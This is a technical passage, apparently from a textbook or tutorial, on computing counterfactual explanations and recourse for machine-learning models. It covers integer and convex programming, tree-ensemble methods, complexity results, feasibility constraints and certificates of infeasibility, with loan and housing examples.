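Solvers usually tackle a MIP by branch and bound, which solves a series of convex programs. Let p be the rise in the applicant's income and q the cut in her debt, and let a, b and c be the votes of the three trees. The forest example becomes

minimise p + q
subject to p ≥ 5a, q ≥ 3b, p ≥ 2c, q ≥ c and a + b + c ≥ 2,

with a, b and c equal to 0 or 1. The solver proceeds as follows:

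1. It lets the votes take any value between 0 and 1. This convex relaxation is an LP with the solution a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and c = 1, at a cost of 3.8. Fractional votes are meaningless, but the solution proves that no counterfactual costs less than 3.8.
2. It splits the problem by fixing the fractional vote a. With a = 0, the other two votes must be 1, which gives the valid counterfactual (42, 7) at a cost of 5.
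3. With a = 1, the relaxation costs 5.75. Every counterfactual in this branch therefore costs at least 5.75, so the solver discards the branch without examining (45, 9) or (45, 7).

The counterfactual (42, 7) is provably optimal. In a larger problem, the solver keeps splitting until no open branch could contain a better one. If it runs out of time first, comparing the best counterfactual found so far with the lowest bound among the open branches shows how far from optimal that counterfactual could be.

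The method's speed depends on how close the relaxations are to the true problem. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum s lies between −L and H, the relaxation allows any output between max(0, s) and H·(s + L)/(H + L). At s = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach 2 if H and L are both 4, and 50 if both are 100. Tight limits on the features reduce H and L, which helps the solver discard branches early.

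Solvers also simplify the problem beforehand, add constraints that cut off fractional solutions, and run internal heuristics to find good answers early. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that better algorithms and hardware have made the best MIP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

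### Integer formulations since 2015

Integer formulations of the problem predate the paper by Wachter and colleagues. Cui and colleagues published one for tree ensembles in 2015. In 2019, Ustun and colleagues formulated a MIP for linear models in which some features are fixed or can move in only one direction. That year, Chris Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, used integer programming to find diverse counterfactuals for data that mix continuous and categorical values.

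*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduced OCEAN, which became the standard exact method for tree ensembles. OCEAN models an input's path through each tree as a flow from the root to a leaf, with one binary variable for each level of the tree. A forest of 100 trees with five levels each needs 500 binary variables for its paths, instead of up to 3,200 with one per leaf. Vidal and Ferry attribute OCEAN's better scaling to this compact formulation and its tight relaxation.

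*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that cannot belong to any solution. Its method, CPCF, numbers the intervals between neighbouring thresholds and replaces each numerical feature with the number of its interval. This loses nothing, because moving a feature within an interval does not change the forest's prediction, and the value in each interval closest to the original input is known in advance. CPCF performed best overall across ten data sets and three types of ensemble. Solvers for logical formulas did particularly well on forests whose trees each cast one vote, while OCEAN remained competitive on some forests that average class scores, especially when it could reuse a model it had already built.

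*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports timings for neural networks on 21 data sets. The networks had two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 units, and so up to 16.8 million activation patterns. With the ReLU encoding, each explanation took 0.31 seconds on average and at most 28 seconds. These times are for an easier problem, however, which is to find a set of features whose change can alter the prediction and from which no feature can be dropped. Such a set is not necessarily the smallest, and it gives no information about distance.

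A separate test on boosted trees involved listing every counterfactual that changes the fewest features possible. The listing hit the five-minute limit in 428 of 3,755 cases, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries.

### Which models are hard

In their 2026 overview of complexity results, Artelt and colleagues show that combining models can make counterfactuals hard to compute, even when they are easy to compute for each model alone. A perceptron in this table is a two-class linear model.

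| Model | On its own | In an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The problem can also be solved in polynomial time for monotonic models, in which raising a feature can move the prediction in only one direction. Extra requirements can make easy cases hard. Even for a perceptron, the problem becomes NP-complete if a ReLU network determines which inputs count as plausible.

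Almost all of these results assume binary features, and the one for perceptrons also depends on how we measure the change. Suppose a rejected applicant needs 2 more points from a linear model with three yes-or-no features. Naming a guarantor adds 1.5 points, while opening a savings plan and cancelling a credit card add 1 each. To find the fewest changes, we take those that add the most points first until the total reaches 2. This always finds the minimum because no other set of the same size adds more points. It also works for features with several categories, since we only need to consider the category of each feature that adds the most points.

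If the guarantor costs 5 and the other two changes cost 4 each, finding the lowest-cost set of changes becomes a knapsack problem. All three together add 3.5 points, so the applicant can leave out changes worth up to 1.5 points, and she wants the omitted changes to have the highest total cost. Points are the weights and costs are the values. Any knapsack problem can be written this way, so finding the lowest-cost counterfactual is NP-hard even for a linear model.

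The best solution here leaves out the guarantor and has a total cost of 8. Taking the changes with the most points per unit of cost first would select the guarantor and one other change, for a total cost of 9. The convex relaxation has a cost of 7, but its solution includes half a savings plan or half a cancelled card.

Knapsack problems are among the easier NP-hard problems. If the costs are whole numbers, we can go through the features one at a time and record the most points available at each total cost. With 50 features whose costs add up to 1,000, this takes about 50,000 steps. Rounding the costs first gives an answer within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

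### Hardness of approximation

Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the penalised form with a squared loss can guarantee an objective value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with just one hidden layer, for forests that average their trees' outputs, and for nearest-neighbour models.

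The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of making a list of clauses true. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". For a forest, the proof goes as follows:

1. Build one small tree per clause. It outputs 0 if the input satisfies the clause and a huge number otherwise.
2. Ask for a counterfactual with a prediction of 0. Only an input that satisfies every clause has this prediction, and every other input gets a prediction of at least M.
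3. If such an input exists, the best objective value is at most the largest possible distance D. An algorithm with approximation factor K would then return a value of at most K·D.
4. Choose M so that M² is greater than K·D. The algorithm's answer must then have a prediction of exactly 0, so it solves the 3-SAT problem.

M can be exponentially large because writing it down takes only polynomially many digits.

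The proof relies on the difficulty of finding any input with the requested prediction, however distant. A bank with accepted applicants on file already has such inputs. If it measures distance by how many of d yes-or-no features change, the closest counterfactual changes at least one feature, and an accepted applicant differs in at most d. Any accepted applicant is therefore at most d times as far away as the closest counterfactual, so an exponential gap cannot arise in the constrained form. For ReLU networks, an earlier result by Weng and colleagues (2018) does limit how closely the optimum can be approximated in that form, but only to a factor of roughly ln n, which is about 7 for 1,000 units.

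Artelt and colleagues stress that their theorems cover binary inputs and worst cases, and that continuous features remain largely unexplored. For forests, the same proof works with continuous features if each tree tests whether a feature is at least 0.5, because the forest then treats the feature as binary. The restriction to worst cases matters more than the restriction to binary inputs, since a forest built from a logic puzzle may have little in common with one trained on loan data.

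### Preparing a forest for many queries

A MIP solver starts again for every person. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, do most of the work once per forest instead:

1. They convert the forest into non-overlapping boxes, each with a single predicted class, by building one large tree that makes the same predictions everywhere.
2. For each class, they arrange the boxes in a KD-tree. This structure repeatedly splits a group of boxes in two and stores the smallest box that encloses each group.
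3. To answer a query, the search always opens the group whose enclosing box is closest to x, and remembers the closest target box found so far. It stops when no unopened group has a closer enclosing box.
4. Clipping x to the closest target box gives the counterfactual.

The search is another form of branch and bound. The enclosing box acts as a convex relaxation of its group, because no box inside it can be closer to x than the enclosing box.

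The main experiments used five data sets and forests of 5 to 100 trees, with 1,000 queries per forest and five repetitions. The table compares the map with OCEAN for forests of 100 trees with five levels. The last column gives the number of queries after which the map saves time overall, counting the 3 to 14 seconds that OCEAN needs to prepare.

| Data set | Features | Building the map | 1,000 queries, map | 1,000 queries, OCEAN | Break-even |
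|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 557 s | 45.2 s | 1,143 s | about 500 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6 | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 619 s | 1 |
| FICO (credit) | 10 | 0.9 s | 17.6 s | 1,273 s | 1 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 467 s | 32.1 s | 42,983 s | 11 |
| Seeds | 7 | 120 s | 8.5 s | 5,069 s | 24 |

Once the map is built, queries are 25 to 1,300 times faster than with OCEAN. The comparison did not include CPCF. Against a faster exact solver, it would take more queries to save the time spent building the map.

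The maps for COMPAS and FICO take up at most 5 megabytes, compared with 1.1 to 3.2 gigabytes for the other three data sets. They are smaller because COMPAS and FICO contain only categorical and binary features, which leave the trees few places to split. None of the data sets has more than ten features before encoding, so the results don't show whether a map would be practical for a forest with 50 numerical features.

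Larger forests mainly increase the preparation time. For the breast cancer data, a forest of 1,000 trees with ten levels took 6,633 seconds to convert, but each query took only 34 milliseconds. A variant of the method stops after a set number of boxes and keeps track of the unexplored regions. If no unexplored region is closer than the closest known target box, the answer is certainly optimal. Otherwise, the error is at most the difference between the distance to that box and the distance to the closest unexplored region.

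With a limit of one million boxes, the variant prepared the same forest in 180 seconds and proved all its test answers optimal. With a limit of 10,000 boxes, it proved at most 1 per cent of its answers optimal on the diabetes data, where its counterfactuals were on average 66 to 80 per cent further away than necessary.

### Choosing a method

An exact solver is a reasonable default when there are few queries or when the rules differ from person to person. Preparing a map makes sense when the forest has few features and the queries are numerous or need instant answers. Feature weights can change between queries without rebuilding the map, but retraining the forest requires a new map.

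Heuristics suit models that are too large for either approach, but their quality varies widely. Feature Tweaking looks for changes that flip a single tree's prediction. In the three-tree example, it would try (45, 10), (40, 7) and (42, 9) and fail, because each gets only one vote. In the experiments with 100 trees, it failed on 41 to 93 per cent of queries. DiCE, a general-purpose sampling method, failed on 1 to 17 per cent and took longer than building the map and answering all 1,000 queries with it.

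LIRE, by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, searches only the boxes that contain a training case. It always found a valid counterfactual and took 0.5 to 24 seconds for 1,000 queries, but its counterfactuals were on average 1.1 to 3.4 times as far from the query as the closest ones.

Ignatiev and colleagues found that, on the small neural networks, the method of Wachter and colleagues returned a valid counterfactual in 89 per cent of cases. Those counterfactuals changed an average of 20 features, compared with 2 for the MIP-based method, probably partly because gradient steps rarely leave a feature unchanged.

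A convex program can often improve a counterfactual found by a heuristic. For a ReLU network, we keep the pattern of active units at that counterfactual and solve an LP or QP for the valid point closest to the original input with the same pattern. This point is at least as close as the heuristic's counterfactual, though a point with a different pattern may be closer.

The bank can also choose a model that avoids the problem. Vidal and Ferry point out that many different models often predict almost equally well, so one can be chosen for other qualities. The exact search takes little computation for a linear model, a single tree or a model with a few prototypes, provided there are few categorical features or their costs are simple.

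A neural network can have a convex target region. Suppose a network computes a risk score, the bank accepts scores of at most 0, and no unit's output has a negative weight in later layers or in the score. The score is then a convex function of the input, and each unit needs only the constraints u ≥ w·x' + b and u ≥ 0, without a binary variable. Overstating u can only raise the computed risk, so the network accepts every point that satisfies the constraints. An LP or QP can therefore find the closest counterfactual for a rejected applicant. Finding the closest rejected point for an accepted applicant still requires a MIP, because the rejected region is generally not convex.

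## Writing domain knowledge as constraints

The class constraint allows every input that the model accepts, including one where the applicant has negative debt or has become ten years younger. Further constraints are needed to exclude such answers. A plausibility constraint restricts the counterfactual x' alone, for example by requiring debt to be at least 0. An actionability constraint restricts the change from x to x', for example by letting debt fall by at most 5. Both are added to the program in the same way, and only their convexity matters for the computation.

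### Rules that keep the problem convex

Most everyday rules are linear equations or inequalities in x', or can be turned into them.

| Rule | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen feature | x'_j = x_j | Age stays the same |
| Range | l ≤ x'_j ≤ u | Debt is at least 0 |
| One-way change | x'_j ≥ x_j | Education cannot fall |
| Limited change | x'_j ≥ x_j − 5 | Debt may fall by at most 5 |
| Budget | weighted sum of absolute changes ≤ B | All changes together take at most 30 months |
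| Accounting identity | x'_1 = x'_2 + x'_3 | Total debt is card debt plus mortgage |
| Ratio | x'_1 ≤ 0.4·x'_2 | Debt is at most 40 per cent of income |
| Linked change | x'_1 − x_1 ≤ x'_2 − x_2 | Account history cannot grow faster than age |

*ElliCE* (2026), a method for computing robust counterfactuals, treats one-way changes as a special case of ranges, with the person's current value as one limit. The linked change comes from *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023), which lists common rules with their equations and provides a Python package for specifying such rules.

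A budget differs from the distance in the objective because it can use other units. Suppose each thousand of debt takes the applicant one month to repay, and each thousand of extra income takes two months of training. A limit of 30 months is then

|debt' − debt| + 2·|income' − income| ≤ 30,

which becomes linear with the same auxiliary variables as the Manhattan distance.

Equality constraints need to be linear, because a curved surface does not contain all the straight segments between its points. Accounting identities are linear, since they only add and subtract.

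The ratio limit debt/income ≤ 0.4 is not linear, but multiplying by income gives the linear constraint debt' ≤ 0.4·income'. This step is valid only if income is positive. A self-employed applicant with a loss of 10 and a debt of 20 has a ratio of −2, which passes the original rule but fails the linear one. The bank presumably meant the linear version. If debt must also be at least 0, the linear version prevents negative income without a separate rule.

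### What a rule costs the applicant

Adding a convex constraint keeps the problem convex, because the intersection of convex sets is convex. But the constraint can only shrink the feasible set, so the closest counterfactual will be at least as far away as before.

For the applicant with income 40 and debt 10, the closest counterfactual under the Manhattan distance was to clear the debt, at a distance of 10. If we add the constraint that her debt can fall by at most 5, the full reduction gives her only 1 of the 2 points she needs. She needs 10 more in income to gain the other point, so the closest counterfactual is now income 50 and debt 5, at a distance of 15.

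In general, if debt may fall by at most L, with L between 0 and 10, the cost is 20 − L. Every unit by which the bank tightens the rule therefore costs her 1 more. Solvers compute this price along with the solution, as the dual value of the constraint. In the CVXPY program from the section on linear models, the rules go in before the problem is built:

```
constraints += [
    x_cf[1] >= x[1] - 5,         # debt may fall by at most 5
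    x_cf[1] >= 0,                # no negative debt
    x_cf[1] <= 0.4 * x_cf[0],    # debt at most 40% of income
]
```

After solving, `constraints[1].dual_value` is 1 for the debt rule, and the values for the other two are 0, because neither affects the answer.

With the rules in the program, the solver can find valid counterfactuals that filtering its finished output would miss. A filter would discard (40, 0) and leave the applicant with no counterfactual, although (50, 5) satisfies the rules. Kothari and colleagues call this kind of failure a blindspot.

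### Rules that break convexity

The table lists six common rules that are not convex. Each has an example of two allowed points whose midpoint is forbidden, and a way to handle it.

| Rule | Allowed points with a forbidden midpoint | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Either clear the debt or leave it at 10 | Debt 0 and debt 10 | One program per option |
| Change at most k features | Only income changes, and only debt changes | Manhattan distance, or one program per set of k features |
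| Raise income by at least 12 or not at all | A rise of 0 and a rise of 12 | One program per case |
| Whole numbers | 2 credit cards and 3 credit cards | Round and check, or use a MIP |
| No working hours without a job | No job with 0 hours, and a job with 40 hours | One program per employment status |
| Pay = hours × wage | 10 hours at 10, and 30 hours at 30 | Freeze a factor, or limit the pay per hour |

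Solving one program per option is exact, but the number of programs grows quickly. Two independent either/or rules need four programs, and ten need 1,024. With 30 features, a limit of three changes needs 4,060 programs and a limit of five needs 142,506. Beyond a few such rules, a mixed-integer program (MIP) with binary variables is the better choice.

Solving the problem without the non-convex rule first is worthwhile, because a solution that happens to satisfy the rule is also optimal for the full problem. This is why the Manhattan distance is a useful substitute for a limit on the number of changes, although it doesn't guarantee that the solution will meet the limit. Each additional rule can force another feature to change, as the debt rule did for the applicant. If she may also change only one feature, cutting debt is no longer enough, and her only option is to raise her income to 60,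 which gives an objective value of 20.

As an example of a minimum step, suppose she can raise her income only by changing jobs, which would add at least 12. The answer (50, 5) breaks this rule. Rounding the raise up to 12 gives (52, 5), which is valid but has a cost of 17. It is better to solve the problem once with income fixed and once with a raise of at least 12. The first case has no solution, and the closest counterfactual in the second is (52, 6), with a cost of 16.

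Products are harder because they offer no short list of options. Working 10 hours at a wage of 10 pays 100, and 30 hours at 30 pays 900. The midpoint has 20 hours, a wage of 20 and pay of 500, but 20 × 20 is 400. There are several ways around this:

- If the wage is frozen at 20, pay = 20·hours is linear.
- If the wage may lie between 18 and 25, and neither the model nor the distance uses it separately, the wage can be left out. The rule becomes 18·hours' ≤ pay' ≤ 25·hours', and dividing pay by hours recovers the wage. This is the change of variables that worked for food prices in linear programs.
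- If pay only has to reach a fixed amount, say 500, the rule hours' × wage' ≥ 500 is convex for positive hours and wages, because it is the same as wage' ≥ 500/hours'. A rule that pay must not exceed 500 is not convex.
- Otherwise, we can try a list of possible wages and solve one program for each. The answer is then only as precise as the list.

### A house that does not add up

In their paper on prototype models, Artelt and Hammer show how one extra constraint changes a counterfactual for a house in Ames, Iowa. The closest counterfactual had a second floor five times the size of the first, so they added a constraint that the second floor be no larger than the first. The table below gives areas in square feet and adds a row to their figures for the sum of the floors.

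| Feature | Original | Counterfactual | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basement | 0 | 0 | 373 |
| First floor | 1,120 | 366 | 1,454 |
| Second floor | 468 | 1,824 | 1,454 |
| Living area | 1,588 | 2,225 | 3,125 |
| *First and second floor together* | *1,588* | *2,190* | *2,908* |

Artelt and Hammer call the last version "plausible", in quotation marks. Its two floors now have equal areas, but they add up to 2,908 square feet, which is 217 less than the house's living area of 3,125. The original areas add up exactly, and those in the first counterfactual were off by only 35 square feet, so the added rule increased the error.

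The data set's documentation, the Journal of Statistics Education's *AmesHousing.txt*, defines the living-area feature as the living area above ground, which excludes the basement. It also lists a feature for low-quality finished space on any floor. Machine Learning Mastery's *Detecting and Overcoming Perfect Multicollinearity in Large Datasets*, a tutorial, checked the data row by row and found that living area equals first floor plus second floor plus low-quality space for every house. The model did not use low-quality space, and this house has none, so the missing constraint is

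living area' = first floor' + second floor'.

For houses with low-quality space, the difference between the living area and the combined area of the two floors should stay at its original value. Either version is a linear equality, so it would have kept the problem convex. It would also have removed a variable, because the floor areas determine the living area.

The rule also gave the house a basement it did not have, which freezing the basement area at 0 would have prevented. The labels are odd too. Artelt and Hammer use 1 for prices of at least $160,000 and 0 for lower prices, and in their table the house goes from 1 to 0. Its predicted price therefore falls below $160,000 as its living area nearly doubles, whereas De Cock (2011), who introduced the data in *Ames, Iowa*, notes that larger houses cost more. The labels may be swapped. If they are correct, the model itself is strange, and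 a rule about floor areas will not fix it.

The rule itself may also be too strict. According to the documentation, houses with built-in garages typically have a room above the garage. If the garage does not count towards the first floor, the second floor of a real house can be larger than the first.

Artelt and Hammer standardised the features, so a rule about square feet has to be converted. With means μ, standard deviations σ and standardised areas z, the floor rule becomes μ₂ + σ₂z₂ ≤ μ₁ + σ₁z₁. Using z₂ ≤ z₁ would be wrong, because it only requires the second floor to be no further above its average, in standard deviations, than the first floor is above its own.

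### Why hand-written rules are expensive

According to *FCx* (2026), feasibility rules can come from experts who write them down or from algorithms that infer dependencies from data. Later sections cover the algorithms. Writing rules by hand takes time and domain knowledge, which may not be available, as Artelt and Hammer noted in 2020.

The time needed grows quickly with the number of features. Rules for single features are manageable, since 30 features need only 30 decisions about what can change and how far. But the identity missing from the house example links three features, and 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If an expert spent ten minutes on each pair, the review would take about 73 hours. Many methods therefore stop at single features. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) supports ranges, frozen features and one-way changes, and acknowledges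 that ignoring links between features is a simplification. It still requires the model's owner to define the rules for every feature, and calls deciding what counts as actionable a major open challenge.

Rules are easy to leave out, and the omission is hard to notice because the program still runs and returns an answer. Incorrect rules are just as hard to notice. One rule in Kothari and colleagues' catalogue is described as requiring that a person without a job have zero working hours, but the printed inequality, employed' ≤ 168·hours' (168 being the hours in a week), allows an unemployed person to work 40 hours. Swapping the features gives the intended rule, hours' ≤ 168·employed'.

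Two checks on the constraints take little computation. Testing the plausibility rules on the training data shows which ones are too strict, because real cases break them. Computing the rank of the data matrix, which is the largest number of columns such that none is a linear combination of the others, can reveal missing linear identities. The Ames tutorial found that 27 numerical columns had a rank of only 26, and traced the difference to the living area. It left out columns with missing values, so it could have overlooked an identity among those. Neither check finds missing actionability rules, since data describing people doesn't show what they can change.

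#### A rule base in print

In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) publish a complete set of hand-written rules for a five-feature model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The rules keep age and sex fixed. They allow education to change by one level, weekly hours to change by 5 or 10, and occupation to change only by moves on a permitted list.

In a test on 1,000 people without the rules, DiCE found a counterfactual for 74 per cent and a random search for 78 per cent, but only 4 and 3 per cent of these counterfactuals obeyed the rules. A search restricted to permitted changes found a counterfactual for 24 per cent. The logic solver used in this search contributed little to the improvement in quality. In a smaller test, random sampling from the permitted changes did equally well, succeeding for 29.5 per cent of people. Random sampling followed by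 a filter succeeded for 22 per cent, because only about one proposal in nine was permitted.

Loosening the rules to allow up to six steps instead of one on the lists of permitted moves raised the success rate from 24 to 83 per cent. The data do not determine this limit, so whoever sets it largely decides how many people receive an explanation. Iakovets and colleagues name their reliance on manually specified rules as a limitation.

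This small rule base has gaps. It allows education to fall, so a person with a doctorate could be advised to hold a lower degree. It also allows education to rise while age stays fixed, even though earning a degree takes years.

### Rules that differ between people

An applicant with a small child may be unable to work longer hours, while another could do so easily. Kothari and colleagues separate such personal constraints from inherent ones, which apply to everyone and which a modeller can find in the data dictionary. Personal constraints are added to the inherent ones, so they can't give a counterfactual to someone who has none under the inherent constraints alone. Someone who does have one under those constraints may still have none she can use.

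*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways to ask people about their limits before computing a counterfactual. People can mark features they cannot change, rank the others by difficulty, or give each one a difficulty score. In a convex program, a marked feature becomes an equality constraint, and a rank or score becomes a weight in the distance function.

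Marking features as unchangeable left more applicants without an answer, but ranking them by difficulty did not. The researchers simulated loan applicants with four changeable features (income, savings, loan duration and loan amount) and ran a grid search that accepted only plausible profiles. The search succeeded for 96 per cent of applicants with all four features available, 80 per cent with three, 54 per cent with two and 22 per cent with one. The average cost rose far less, but it covers only the applicants who still had an answer. When applicants ranked the features instead, the success rate stayed at 96 per cent, and the share told to change their hardest feature fell from 61 per cent to between 39 and 49 per cent.

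The researchers drew these preferences at random because they had no representative data from real people, so the percentages may not hold at a real bank. The wording of the questions also matters. Someone who marks a feature as impossible to change when it is only difficult may rule out every solution, a problem the next section covers. But if the questions only let people rank features, they can't report that changing one is truly impossible.

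*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a way to find the limits. Participants chose between two recommendations, and the researchers then increased the change in one of them step by step. If a participant accepted an income change of $8,000 but rejected $8,500, her limit lay between the two. Participants could also switch because the other recommendation had become more attractive, so the researchers checked their reasons. The resulting limited-change rule can go directly into the program, but finding it takes a series of questions for each feature and person.

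Another approach is to change the model so that the rules add less to the cost of counterfactuals. Altmeyer and colleagues train models to rely less on features that people cannot change. Across nine data sets, this cut the cost of counterfactuals with protected features by 18 per cent on average, but results ranged from a 66 per cent reduction to a 35 per cent increase. They warn that a model's owner could misuse the method by steering explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change.

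### The case for writing rules by hand

Hand-written constraints can be misused in the same way. If the bank requires debt to stay fixed, the loan applicant's only option is to earn 20 more. But an auditor can read this rule in a single line, and its dual value shows how much relaxing it slightly would reduce the change she has to make.

Reading the rules for the income model, for example, reveals that no sequence of permitted job changes leads from craft or machine work to clerical, sales or managerial work. A mechanic who asks how to earn more will therefore never be shown an office job. This may be a deliberate judgement about realistic careers or an oversight, but either way someone can object to it. Few people would have found the same restriction in the weights of a neural network.

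Hand-written rules also need no training data, and they hold for unusual applicants as well as typical ones. An identity such as the one for living area is true by definition, so estimating it from examples could only add error.

Constraints are also easy to correct. If the applicant says she can repay 8 of her debt instead of 5, the bank changes one number and solves again. The counterfactual becomes income 44 and debt 2, and the cost falls from 15 to 12.

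## Checking whether any counterfactual exists

Each added rule shrinks the set of permitted counterfactuals, possibly until none are left. The program is then infeasible, meaning no permitted change would alter the decision. Researchers call the ability to change a decision "recourse", and call a person's prediction "fixed" if she has none.

Suppose the loan applicant with income 40 and debt 10 cannot get her debt below 5 or her income above 48. The best point she can reach is (48, 5), which scores 4.8 − 1 − 4 = −0.2, so the bank would reject her even if she did everything possible. This result doesn't show her how to get the loan, but it gives her grounds to contest the model or the limits.

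### A proof that anyone can check

With two features, the best reachable point is obvious. With 50 features and rules that link them, it is not, but a short proof still exists. Write the applicant's three constraints with all the features on the left:

income ≤ 48
−debt ≤ −5
−0.1·income + 0.2·debt ≤ −4.

Now multiply the income limit by 0.1 and the debt limit by 0.2, and add both to the class constraint. The features cancel, leaving

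0 ≤ 4.8 − 1 − 4 = −0.2.

This is false, so no income and debt can satisfy all three constraints. The multipliers 0.1, 0.2 and 1 are a certificate of infeasibility, which a regulator can check using only arithmetic, without having to trust the bank's solver.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible system of linear inequalities has such a certificate. For any matrix A and vector b, exactly one of these statements is true:

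- Some x satisfies Ax ≤ b.
- Some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy = 0 and b·y = −1.

The vector y lists the multipliers. The condition Aᵀy = 0 makes the features cancel, and b·y = −1 makes the right-hand side negative. Any negative number would work in place of −1, since the multipliers can be rescaled. Here, multiplying them by 5 gives multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 5 and a right-hand side of −1.

Solvers return these multipliers when they report that a linear program is infeasible. Even in a large program, the conflict often involves only a few constraints (*Retrieving infeasibility certificates*, in the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK).

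With curved constraints, the corresponding lemma does not always prove infeasibility. *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility* (2015) notes this for conic programs, which include second-order cone and semidefinite programs. The lemma can fail when points come ever closer to satisfying the constraints but never satisfy them, as when a variable must be at least 1/income and at most 0, and income has no upper limit. Finite limits on all the variables prevent this.

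### Which rule to relax

The certificate also shows how far the limits would have to move. The right-hand side is 0.2 too low. Raising the income limit by 1 adds 0.1 to it, and lowering the debt limit by 1 adds 0.2. The applicant therefore needs an income limit of 50 instead of 48, or a debt limit of 4 instead of 5. Moving both limits half as far also works. A rule with a multiplier of 0 is not part of the conflict, so relaxing that rule alone cannot resolve it.

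These amounts may not be enough if the rules conflict in more than one way. Suppose the applicant's time budget from the previous section is only 20 months, and that cutting debt takes one month per thousand while raising income takes two. Cutting her debt by 5 thousand takes 5 months and adds 1 point. In the other 15 months she can raise her income by 7.5 thousand, which adds 0.75 points, so she has 1.75 of the 2 points she needs. Raising the income limit would not help, because the debt and time limits alone rule out a counterfactual.

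Slack variables deal with all the conflicts at once:

1. Separate the rules that must hold, such as accounting identities and debt of at least 0, from limits that someone could relax.
2. Give each of these limits a slack variable s ≥ 0 that measures how far the counterfactual may exceed it. The applicant's limits become income ≤ 48 + s₁ and debt ≥ 5 − s₂.
3. Minimise a weighted sum of the slacks, with larger weights for limits that are harder to relax. The class constraint stays in force.
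4. Show the non-zero slacks to whoever set those limits. If they agree to the changes, solve the original problem again with the new limits.

In CVXPY, with the variables defined earlier, this becomes:

```
s = cp.Variable(2, nonneg=True)       # slack on income and debt
weight = np.array([1.0, 1.0])         # difficulty of relaxing each limit
relaxed = [
    w @ x_cf + b >= 0,
    x_cf[0] <= 48 + s[0],
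    x_cf[1] >= 5 - s[1],
    x_cf[1] >= 0,
]
cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(weight @ s), relaxed).solve()
print(s.value)                        # approximately [0, 1]
```

With equal weights, the solution lowers the debt limit by 1. If that limit is three times as hard to relax, the solution raises the income limit by 2 instead. With the 20-month rule added and held fixed, the debt limit must fall by 1.67 to resolve both conflicts. If the program with slacks is infeasible, the model conflicts with rules that must hold, and only a different model can give the person recourse.

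### The price of a rule

When a counterfactual exists, the dual values of the constraints, which are their prices, also prove that it is the closest one. Suppose the applicant's income limit is 52 and her debt limit is still 5. Her closest counterfactual under the Manhattan distance is again (50, 5), at a distance of 15. The dual values are 10 for the class constraint, 1 for the debt limit and 0 for the income limit. Using them as multipliers gives

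10·(0.1·income − 0.2·debt − 4) + 1·(debt − 5) ≥ 0,

which simplifies to income − debt ≥ 45. The distance from (40, 10) is at least (income − 40) + (10 − debt), or income − debt − 30, so every counterfactual is at least 15 away.

The class constraint therefore has a price too. Raising the required score by 0.1 increases the distance by 1.

These multipliers hold only for small changes to the limits. With a debt limit of 7, the applicant would need an income of 54, which exceeds her income limit, so no counterfactual would exist. Her income limit of 52 has a multiplier of 0, but lowering it below 50 would also leave her without a counterfactual. In a convex program, a limit's multiplier never falls as the limit tightens. Loosening the limit therefore lowers the minimum objective value by at most the multiplier times the size of the change, and tightening it raises that value by at least as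 much.

### What a failed search proves

| Search | Outcome | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| One convex program | Infeasible | No counterfactual exists |
| One program per region | All infeasible | No counterfactual exists |
| One program per region | Some infeasible | None exists in those regions |
| Mixed-integer program | Infeasible after a complete search | No counterfactual exists |
| Mixed-integer program | Time limit reached | Nothing |
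| Convex relaxation, which adds points | Infeasible | No counterfactual exists |
| Convex approximation that leaves points out | Infeasible | Nothing |
| Gradient search, sampling or another local method | Nothing found | Nothing |

For prototype models, each program has a solution unless added rules make it infeasible. In the earlier example with two target prototypes, a counterfactual needs a first feature of at least 2 or a second feature of at least 1.5. Capping the first feature at 1.8 makes one program infeasible, but the other still returns (1, 1.5). If a further rule caps the second feature below 1.5, the other program also becomes infeasible and no counterfactual exists.

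Even for a single convex program, whether a counterfactual is found depends on the safety margin ε. With limits of 50 on income and 5 on debt, the applicant can score exactly 0, which the model accepts, but a program that requires a score of 0.0001 is infeasible. If the slacks are this small, the program is infeasible because of the margin rather than the rules.

Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, the general-purpose sampling method, on people whom a boosted-tree model had rejected for home-equity credit. DiCE found no counterfactual for 42.7 per cent of them, but an exhaustive check showed that about half of those people did have recourse.

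### Auditing linear credit models

A bank can run a feasibility check on everyone it rejects. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) developed such a check for linear models. Its integer program gives each changeable feature a grid of permitted values. For each rejected person, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the easiest permitted change or prove that none existed.

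They measured the difficulty of a change by its largest percentile shift. A difficulty of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles of the population. A single audit with loose limits therefore also shows who would lose recourse under stricter ones. If no feature may move by more than 50 percentiles, for example, everyone whose easiest change has a difficulty above 0.5 loses recourse.

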